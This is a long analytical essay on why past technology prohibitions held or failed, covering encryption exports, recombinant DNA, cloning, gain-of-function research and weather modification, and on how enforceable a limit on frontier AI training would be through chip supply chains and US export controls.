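Vermeer cites a later case, the radio standard TETRA, which police and other emergency services use in many countries. In 2023 researchers disclosed that one of its encryption methods, which its designers had weakened to satisfy export rules, reduced an 80-bit key to 32 bits. A laptop can search the remaining 4.3 billion or so keys in under a minute.

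## Did the prohibitions cause the restraint, or would little have happened anyway?

The prohibitions caused some of the restraint, mostly by delaying work or moving it elsewhere. The evidence for this is good on exported encryption software and federally funded biology, weaker on human cloning, and almost absent on weather modification.

When people don't do something forbidden, the ban is only one possible reason. It may be too difficult, or hardly anyone may want to do it, as with cloud seeding in Florida. People may also be doing it in secret. Jeffrey Heninger notes in the AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

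Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things. If a rule is restraining people, the activity should fall when the rule takes effect, recover when it ends, and continue where it doesn't apply. If the work is too hard, people should fail at it even where it is legal. Secrecy is the hardest to rule out, because outsiders can't tell a well-hidden programme from compliance.

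### The argument that bans only delay

The best-known form of the sceptical view is the "technological completion conjecture", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectured that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

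He reasons that general knowledge and instruments keep improving even when funders or governments neglect one line of research. Eventually somebody reaches the same capability by another route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Something like this could happen with cloning. The Oregon researchers who turned skin cells into eggs in 2025 were not trying to make clones, but they were practising the first half of the cloning procedure.

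Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. The conjecture has no deadline and allows that people may obtain a capability without using it, so it is compatible with a ban that holds for a century. No historical case could refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the technology will come later. It is therefore little help in deciding whether a pause of five or fifty years would work.

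Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman separately discovered the process now used to smelt the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The early history of gene splicing fits this pattern. Paul Berg's laboratory alone held back from cloning spliced DNA, and other biologists soon did it.

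Barnett and colleagues also respond to the obvious counterexamples. They argue that Americans could give up building nuclear power plants because they had coal and gas, so nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, are a better test. Cloning, they say, would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation without clones proves little. They conclude that bans fail against technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military gains.

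This is a serious argument, although Barnett and colleagues run a company that wants to automate jobs and end their essay by advertising for engineers. Its weakness is that independent invention shows only that stopping one inventor achieves little, not what happens when a rule stops all of them, since nobody had banned aluminium smelting or the telephone. They also say that American efforts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years, but they leave out what the controls did to ordinary software before then.

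### Technologies that people left alone

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected examples for the other side in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). By his count, governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. In England, people neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, apparently because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

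Maas suspects that his list is too short, because abandoned projects leave few records and people looking back tend to assume that anything nobody built could never have worked. But he gathered cases of restraint without counting the technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so his list can't give a success rate. Many of his cases also didn't involve a prohibition. Early electric cars, for instance, lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine. Maas finds that treaty commitments, public pressure or worries about risk explain the restraint in only a few cases. At least one of his explanations looks wrong. He credits treaties with ending weather control in the Vietnam era, but the American rainmaking campaign stopped about five years before any country could sign the ENMOD treaty.

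AI Impacts looks more narrowly for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose a promising one to study. This search has the same bias as Maas's survey because it begins with technologies that people resisted. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It lists other entries, including the genetic engineering of humans, only as "plausible".

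AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century. However, most of that benefit would be spread across the world, and no company or government could collect it, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue it. Rick Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt the lessons he drew from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

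Nuclear power is the most persuasive of the three. Heninger points out that no American reactor started after 1978 was finished until 2023. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Heninger attributes this to regulators, who kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much, while the rest of the economy kept growing.

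Korzekwa reports that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, and he thinks differences in regulation help explain why France built so many more. Engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply. This makes the cause harder to identify, because a rule can keep a technology expensive or difficult, and people may later cite the expense as proof that the rule was unnecessary. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that Americans had other ways to make electricity, and the United States never banned nuclear power.

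Only one of these surveys puts numbers on cause. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated how far protest had raised the probability of several past halts. Harrison's ranges include:

- 30 to 60 percentage points for the cancellation of a Harvard solar geoengineering experiment, which had planned a test flight in Sweden
- 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s
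- 10 to 30 points for Germany's decision to close its nuclear power plants
- 1 to 15 points for Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons

Harrison corrected the method after a reader spotted a mistake. Harrison had originally treated each halt as certain once people had protested. If protest raised the chance of a halt from 40 to 60 per cent and the halt then happened, the protest added 20 percentage points, but the original method would have given 60.

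Even the corrected figures are educated guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, chose halts in which protest might have mattered, and had taken part in AI protests. The figures also measure the effect of protest, which can differ from the effect of a ban because protesters can win a ban that changes nothing.

### Two versions of one browser

The surveys compare technologies that differ in too many ways at once. Comparing people or products that differed in little except whether a rule applied to them is more useful, and the export controls on encryption come closest to such an experiment. Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a version with weaker encryption for export at the same time, so technical difficulty can't explain the export version's shorter keys. Lack of demand can't either, since foreign customers soon got the stronger encryption once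 the rules changed.

If anything, the comparison understates the effect, because many companies sold the weak version to Americans too. Its main limitation is that it measures key length rather than the secrecy of messages. It doesn't show how much more the NSA could read, or how many of the people whose messages it most wanted to read had switched to PGP.

### Before and after the 1974 letter

For recombinant DNA, we can compare the same biologists a few months apart. They already had a method that worked, and many wanted to use it, yet nobody is known to have done the deferred experiments until the pause ended. The biologists hadn't lost their skill or interest in July 1974, so the letter calling for the pause is the most likely cause of the restraint.

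When Berg postponed his own experiment in 1971, he affected only who did it first, but when he and his colleagues used the letter to ask everyone to stop, everyone apparently did. The main difficulty in crediting the letter is that the worry behind it might have made many biologists wait even without it. The pause also lasted only seven months, and some laboratories wouldn't have finished a forbidden experiment in that time anyway. The letter probably delayed a modest number of experiments by less than a year.

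### The same research with different money

The American funding rule must have kept federally funded scientists out of IVF research, because private clinics showed that the work was possible and that people wanted it. But we can't tell from the clinics' success how much basic research the rule prevented.

Two teams have tried to measure this for a later rule, President Bush's decision in August 2001 to fund work only on existing embryonic stem cell lines. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy, as a measure of how much new work built on them. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that had emerged at about the same time and that the policy didn't affect. If American scientists lost ground to foreigners only in stem cells, the policy was the likelier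 cause, but if they lost ground in both fields, the cause was probably something general, such as the growth of science in Asia.

American stem cell output was about 59 per cent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent lower from 2004 to 2007, compared with foreign work and after allowing for the trend in RNA interference research. In 2007 alone, the gap was too small to detect. Scientists at leading universities, and those with foreign partners, recovered best. Privately funded research was legal throughout but could require a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

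American output had already fallen by about half in 2001, which is difficult to explain by a policy that came in August, because papers usually take at least six months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which is plausible but hard to check.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted stem cell papers directly and found no significant overall effect. Between 1999 and 2010, Americans contributed to 34 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same share as in RNA interference and more than the 29 per cent in other stem cell research. State governments had replaced much of the missing money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the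 field's first five years, so even a steep early fall would hardly show in the decade's total.

Stricter rules seem to have had a larger and more lasting effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, where laws or cultural norms constrained embryonic stem cell research. Those countries produced only 11 per cent of embryonic stem cell papers, but 28 per cent of other stem cell papers. Scientists in California who lost federal grants could apply for state ones, but no grant could help scientists whose countries had outlawed the work. However, countries don't adopt such laws at random. Where many citizens object to embryo research, many scientists may object too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the law.

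### Why gene editing happened and cloning didn't

Many governments restrict both cloned and gene-edited babies, yet only gene-edited ones are known to exist. He Jiankui could add CRISPR to ordinary IVF, which was much easier than cloning. If prohibitions alone explained the absence of cloned babies, we would expect them to have prevented gene-edited ones too. The difficulty of cloning probably explains much of that absence.

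This comparison depends heavily on one man, and the two technologies differ in more than how easy they are to carry out. Cloning offers most parents nothing they want. The penalties also differed. The Chinese guidelines on gene editing carried no criminal punishment, while Britain had already made implanting a clone a crime.

The bans may also have kept human cloning difficult by preventing doctors from practising on patients, much as regulation kept reactors expensive. But scientists can legally clone monkeys in some countries, and most of their attempts still fail, so biology is probably the larger obstacle.

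### Grading the evidence

There is no equally clear comparison for gain-of-function research. The 2025 order interrupted the forty projects that NIH suspended, but nobody has shown whether it reduced dangerous research worldwide, since scientists with other funding could continue.

The evidence is weakest for weather modification, because the three American states with bans had no seeding programmes to stop. The best sign of restraint in this field comes from an unwritten taboo among scientists on geoengineering research. Korzekwa reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Many researchers had evidently been able to do the work but had held back.

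These comparisons cover about a decade at most, so none of them could show that a prohibition permanently stopped something that many people wanted and knew how to do.

| Case | Evidence that the prohibition caused restraint | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Strong | Weaker keys in mass-market software for several years |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly strong | A modest number of experiments delayed by months |
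| Gain-of-function research | Strong for suspended projects, weak beyond them | Federally funded work interrupted; worldwide effect unknown |
| Human cloning | Weak for cloned babies, fairly strong for related embryo research | Some deterrence of cloning; embryo research delayed or moved |
| Weather modification | Very weak | Little visible change |

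## What distinguishes the prohibitions that lasted from those that failed?

Prohibitions have lasted when few people wanted to do what they forbade, or when officials could loosen them without repealing them. Biologists and software companies also obeyed rules against things they badly wanted to do, some because they expected to be legally allowed to resume soon, and others because they depended on someone else for money, materials or a licence.

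Most research on this question is about weapons, which rulers have been trying to ban since ancient times.

### What makes a ban hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to modern treaties on cluster bombs. It concludes that success depends partly on whether governments want the restriction, which depends on how useful the weapon is and how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but they give their owners a decisive advantage, so the countries that have them have kept them. Gas is useful too, since it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but most armies can do without it.

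The restriction also has to be workable. Scharre and Lamberth judge this by whether the line is clear, whether soldiers can obey it during a war, whether each side can tell what the other is doing, and how many countries have to agree. The rules on submarines failed because submarine crews could not obey them safely. The rules required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to protect its crew, but a surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shell. In the First World War, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, and Germany eventually sank ships without warning. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines might have worked better because it would have left less to argue about.

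They find that it made little difference whether a prohibition was legally binding. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars, while an informal agreement not to export the means of making chemical and biological weapons has mostly held. They think armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Of the prohibitions in this history, only ENMOD, the treaty against weather warfare, could be upheld by that fear. A biologist who breaks a research pause, for example, has no reason to fear that a rival will retaliate with the same experiment.

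Governments could make cheating on arms control agreements very difficult by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that they usually refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to defeat the country in a war. In the 1990s, for example, the United States wanted inspectors to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, the United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

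Countries agree to limits more easily when outsiders can check compliance from a distance, or when inspectors can check for the restricted item without seeing anything else. Between the world wars the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but they could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missile. The Americans had devised a sensor that could recognise the banned type as it left a factory without revealing the design of any other missile.

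*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares how hard 24 technologies are to inspect, based on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, they will also see more unrelated secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments have let them in because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial work. Drones and cyber weapons are widely used and hard to tell apart from civilian products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and find almost no agreements there.

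Their study leaves out cryptography because it supports weapons but isn't one itself. By their measures, it would probably belong in the dead zone, since the same code can protect a bank or an army. But the American export controls had a better chance than a treaty between rivals would have had, because the US government was policing its own companies and didn't need to inspect a foreign country.

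A pause on research can sometimes work without inspectors, because the researchers may want it themselves. Herzog and Parson think their support helps because researchers don't like to stop alone, as Paul Berg did in 1971, while rivals publish. A joint promise reduces that worry, and colleagues can put pressure on anyone who hesitates. Herzog and Parson expect this to work less well in a large field whose members have few ties to one another.

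They also think a pause needs a sensible scope and an exit condition strict enough to satisfy outsiders. The scope was fairly easy to set for recombinant DNA, because the main danger was an escape from the laboratory. It would be harder to set for solar geoengineering, where a small outdoor trial differs from full use only in degree. The exit condition for the flu researchers' pause never satisfied outsiders.

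### The cases side by side

The first table compares the conditions under which each prohibition operated. The entries for gain and detection are rough judgements.

| Prohibition | Who had to obey | Chokepoint | Gain from breaking it | Clarity of the line | Chance of detection | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | A small field of biologists worldwide | Enzymes and plasmids, partly in the signatories' hands | High: credit for publishing first | Clear for two types of experiment | High, because credit required publication | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment |
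| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Federally funded laboratories | Grants | High in races such as the one for insulin | Detailed but easy to misread | Moderate: gossip, journalists, campaigners | None, but NIH can revise them |
| Cloning bans, from 1997 | Everyone in the places with bans, though few could clone | Skilled teams and surrogate mothers | Low for most people; fame for a few | Clear for births, disputed for embryos | Low for a secret attempt | Usually none |
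| Flu researchers' pause, 2012 | 39 signatories | None | Moderate: a lead over colleagues | Clear | High, because credit required publication | Sixty days at first, then open-ended |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Federally funded researchers | Grants | Moderate | Blurred: it turned on what researchers could reasonably expect | Moderate: funders read proposals and reports | Adoption of a new policy |
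| ENMOD, 1978 | 78 governments | None | Low: effects hard to measure or aim | Vague threshold | Low | None |
| State weather bans, from 2024 | Everyone in three US states | Airports, in Florida | Very low | Fairly clear, but depends on purpose | Low | None |
| Encryption export controls, to 2000 | US companies and programmers | Export licences | Low until the 1970s, high by the 1990s | Clear on key length | High: much of the evasion was public | None |

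The second table gives the results.

| Prohibition | Compliance | Leakage | Years in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Complete, as far as anyone knows | None known | Seven months | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| NIH guidelines | High, with a few known breaches | Little: most private firms followed them anyway | 50 | Still in force, much looser; replacement in draft |
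| Cloning bans | No proven breach | Legal embryo research; perhaps a few failed attempts at a birth | 29 for the US funding ban | Still in force |
| Flu researchers' pause | No known breach | Open to anyone who had not signed | One | The signatories ended it |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Apparently high; dispute over work in Wuhan | Private and foreign-funded work | Three | A review framework replaced it |
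| ENMOD | No formal complaint; possible breach at the Kakhovka Dam | Peaceful weather modification | 48 | Still in force |
| State weather bans | No violation found in Florida | Cloud seeding in western states | One or two | Still in force |
| Encryption export controls | High among large companies, low among free-software programmers | Foreign products | About 50 | The government dropped most of them |

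### When it pays to break a rule

A simple model shows how several of these conditions work together. Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule. It has a chance p of getting caught, and would then pay a penalty F. If it waits, it can expect to do the same thing lawfully later, which is worth R to it today. If it breaks the rule, it loses that later opportunity. The company does better by breaking the rule when

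G > p × F + R

The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars. The penalty is always 12, so a 50 per cent chance of getting caught costs the company 6 on average.

| Situation | Gain (G) | Expected penalty (p × F) | Lawful return (R) | Gain must exceed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause | 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 | Obey |
| Demand for the product grows | 15 | 6 | 6 | 12 | Break |
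| The pause becomes permanent | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Break |
| The chance of getting caught falls to 10 per cent | 10 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 | Break |
| A permanent ban, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and little demand | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | Obey |

As demand grows, the company starts breaking the rule once the gain passes 12, even though enforcement hasn't changed. Rivals can also push it to break the rule by taking the market first, which reduces the value of waiting. The last row resembles ENMOD or the Florida ban, where enforcement is weak and the rule has no end date, but hardly anyone has a reason to break it.

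Coe and Vaynman have a more elaborate version for two governments, in which the penalty for cheating is losing the deal. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × A − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, A is the advantage a cheat would get from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, because in the model a finished weapon also reveals the cheating. If λ is 20 per cent and τ is 50 per cent, that chance is 60 per cent.

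Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections could be perfect and reveal nothing except whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. A state that cheated would then get no more of a head start than it would have had without a deal, so both sides could forgo the weapon and save the money.

The simple model leaves out a third choice, which mattered a great deal for encryption. As the foreign market grew, American companies had more to gain from breaking the export rules, but the large ones mostly obeyed them because they had too much other business to lose. Instead, they hired programmers abroad, where the rules allowed it, and lobbied to change the law. A rule can therefore collapse while those with the most to gain from breaking it are still obeying it.

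The model also assumes that people decide whether to comply by weighing what they would gain and lose. But many biologists in 1974 were worried about the experiments, and Axel Ullrich, who used an uncertified plasmid at UCSF in 1977, thought he had permission.

### What predicts obedience

The best single predictor of whether a prohibition lasted is how much people stood to gain by breaking it. Few people had much to gain from a cloned baby, weather warfare or cloud seeding in Florida, and nobody has proved a breach of those bans. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the worst fit, because many biologists stood to gain a great deal by breaking it, yet apparently all of them waited. They expected to be allowed to resume within months, which explains why they waited, but it is easy to add such an explanation once the result is known.

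Scharre and Lamberth count ENMOD as a success and say that environmental weapons would "undoubtedly have military value". The second claim seems too confident, given how much trouble scientists have had showing that cloud seeding works at all. If it is right, ENMOD is much more impressive than its critics think.

Maas, in Verfassungsblog, lists features that seem to have helped governments or companies give up a technology on their own. A working product would have taken a long time to develop, the payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. Most of these features reduce the gain from continuing. Human cloning has several of them, although the early steps are useful for other medical research.

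The next best predictor of whether a prohibition lasted is a chokepoint, something people need that the enforcer can withhold. NIH could withhold grants, and the Commerce and State Departments could refuse export licences. But the programmers who posted free encryption software needed nothing from the government, so it had no such control over them. ENMOD fits this predictor worst, because no supplier or funder could stop an air force from seeding clouds, yet no government is known to have resumed using rainmaking as a weapon.

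Scientists in the field supported both the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and the 2012 pause in H5N1 transmission research, and they complied with both. Many of the scientists affected by the 2014 US pause in gain-of-function funding opposed it, but they seem to have stopped anyway. The government was paying for their work, so it didn't need their agreement. Scientists' support matters most when nobody controls the money or materials they need.

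A prohibition is also more likely to last if few people have both the ability and the desire to break it, which matters more than how many people the law covers. Cloning bans apply to whole populations, but at most a few hundred people might be able to make a serious attempt. ENMOD is again the exception, because many of its 78 members could seed clouds.

The chance of detection is a surprisingly poor predictor of which prohibitions lasted. Programmers broke the encryption rules in public, and the government seldom punished anyone. The bans that are hardest to police have the fewest known violations, perhaps because few people want to break them, or because nobody would notice if they did. Detection probably matters more between rival governments, which are more likely to respond to cheating when they find it.

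Clarity matters least among the factors that distinguish the prohibitions that lasted. The 40-bit limit on encryption exports was about as clear as a rule can be, but it didn't survive the 1990s, while ENMOD's vague threshold has lasted for decades. People don't always exploit even an obvious gap. Cook-Deegan points out that the American rules on fetal research defined a fetus as beginning at implantation. A scientist could therefore have argued for federal money to study a younger embryo that somebody else had created with private funds, but nobody tested the argument.

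Clear rules prevent mistakes, such as Ullrich's or the suspension of fairly safe tuberculosis projects in 2025. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments that ban a new weapon in advance to define it by its purpose, because technical details go out of date. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys supports their advice, since faster computers made such keys easy to break. But purpose is harder to prove. Someone accused under Florida's law against weather modification, for instance, could claim to have had another purpose.

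### What predicts a long life

How well people obey a prohibition is a poor guide to how long it will last. Biologists obeyed the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments almost perfectly, and it ended after seven months because they had met the condition for lifting it. Encryption controls lasted about fifty years, although many programmers ignored them towards the end.

Low demand is the best predictor of durability. The cloning bans and ENMOD survive partly because hardly anyone is pressing for human cloning or weather warfare. The encryption controls also met little opposition until businesses wanted encryption, and most of the controls were gone about twenty-five years later. A ban on something nobody wants can last for decades without restraining anyone, so its age is weak evidence that it works.

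The NIH guidelines fit this pattern least well, because they have lasted fifty years even though recombinant DNA became one of the most useful techniques in biology. NIH preserved them by relaxing them until scientists had little reason to oppose them. Officials also loosened the encryption controls in the 1990s, but too slowly to keep up with advances in computing and customer demand. The much weaker controls that replaced them in 2000 are still in force.

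Leakage can make a prohibition last longer or end sooner, depending on who benefits. American scientists who lost federal money for embryo research could sometimes get private or state money instead, which probably made the restriction easier to tolerate. With encryption, much of the benefit went to foreign competitors such as Brokat, and American companies became desperate to change the rules. Similarly, Scharre and Lamberth write that American and Soviet limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles held during the Cold War but later collapsed, partly because of worries about missiles in countries that had not signed.

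An exit condition is a poor guide to how long a pause will last. The 2014 funding pause lasted three times as long as officials expected, and California made its five-year cloning ban permanent. Herzog and Parson cite a 1994 trade agreement that suspended a disputed type of complaint about patents and other intellectual property for five years. Governments were still extending the suspension in 2015, without seriously discussing the dispute. For a moratorium on solar geoengineering, Herzog and Parson suggest a first term of perhaps ten years, followed by regular reviews that could change what it covers.

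### What so few cases can't establish

Eight prohibitions are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Even if each condition is rated only high or low, there are 64 possible combinations, and eight cases cover at most eight. Some conditions also occur together, as in the 1974 pause, which combined a small field, a chokepoint, insider support and an early end. Any one of these might have been enough for the pause to hold, or all four might have been necessary.

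The cases aren't independent either. The NIH guidelines grew out of the 1974 pause, and the flu researchers deliberately copied that pause. Most of the evidence is American, and two of the eight rules restrict the same kind of virus research. The state weather bans are too recent to show whether they will last. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, so they may be tempted to assume that if people obeyed a rule, they had little reason to break it.

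Larger studies reduce some of these problems but don't remove them. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to military missiles having come to look less like civilian space rockets. Jane Vaynman is an author of both studies, and the two developments happened at about the same time.

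## Would a limit on frontier AI development be easier or harder to enforce?

A limit on training new frontier models would probably be easier to enforce than the encryption export rules were, but it would have to hold back people with much more to gain. Training needs huge numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, which gives governments a stronger chokepoint than they had in any of the five older cases. But once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no government can get it back.

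### Why training needs so many chips

To train a language model, a computer guesses the next word in a piece of text, compares the guess with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It does this trillions of times. Under a US rule of January 2025, a model counted as one of the most advanced if training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At the practical rate, one chip would take about 8,000 years to do 10²⁶ calculations, and 100,000 chips would take about a month.

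Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the best ones. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 1974, a biologist who couldn't get the enzyme EcoRI from Herbert Boyer's laboratory could have learned to purify it, but nobody can build a leading chip factory in a few months.

The chips constantly exchange results during training, so companies pack them together in very large data centres. The largest in November was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which could power about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In September, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity,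 according to its *AI data centers*.

China is the main country trying to escape this chokepoint. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps would put Huawei's total computing power at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

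But Chinese companies don't need chips as good as Nvidia's to train a good model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for domestic chips is full of bugs. When they can't get Western chips, they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

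### The chip export controls

The American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China is the closest thing to an ongoing test of this chokepoint. It limits who can buy chips rather than how capable a model may be, but a limit on training would probably depend on the same companies and officials.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips for China begin, and later tighten |
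| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide and a control on some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Officials start considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and adds licences for five more countries |

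Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, presumed it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

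The Bureau then granted licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), though the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in the quarter ending in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

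Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau thinks buyers are especially likely to pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

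The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The firm also calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If the rentals were lawful, they were leakage through a gap that the new rule closes, but if they were unlawful, they were large-scale evasion that officials failed to stop.

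Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty.

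The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). If a tenth of those chips were diverted, the case would be more than seven times as large as the Texas case.

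Even so, policy changes may matter more than smuggling. In half a year, officials approved about six times as many chips for China as the middle estimate of the number smuggled there in a year, though the chips were not all the same type and many of those approved may never have arrived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The administration is also divided. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, which is an unusual disclosure for an agency to make about its own regulations.

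The controls have apparently left China short of computing power without leaving its models far behind. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American one. A country can therefore get close to the frontier with much less hardware. The controls may still have slowed China, because without them its companies might have been level with American ones or even ahead.

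### How many companies would have to obey?

Few companies train the most capable models. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's own service. That is fewer than the 39 flu researchers who signed the 2012 pause. More companies develop open-weight models, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China, and Amazon in the United States.

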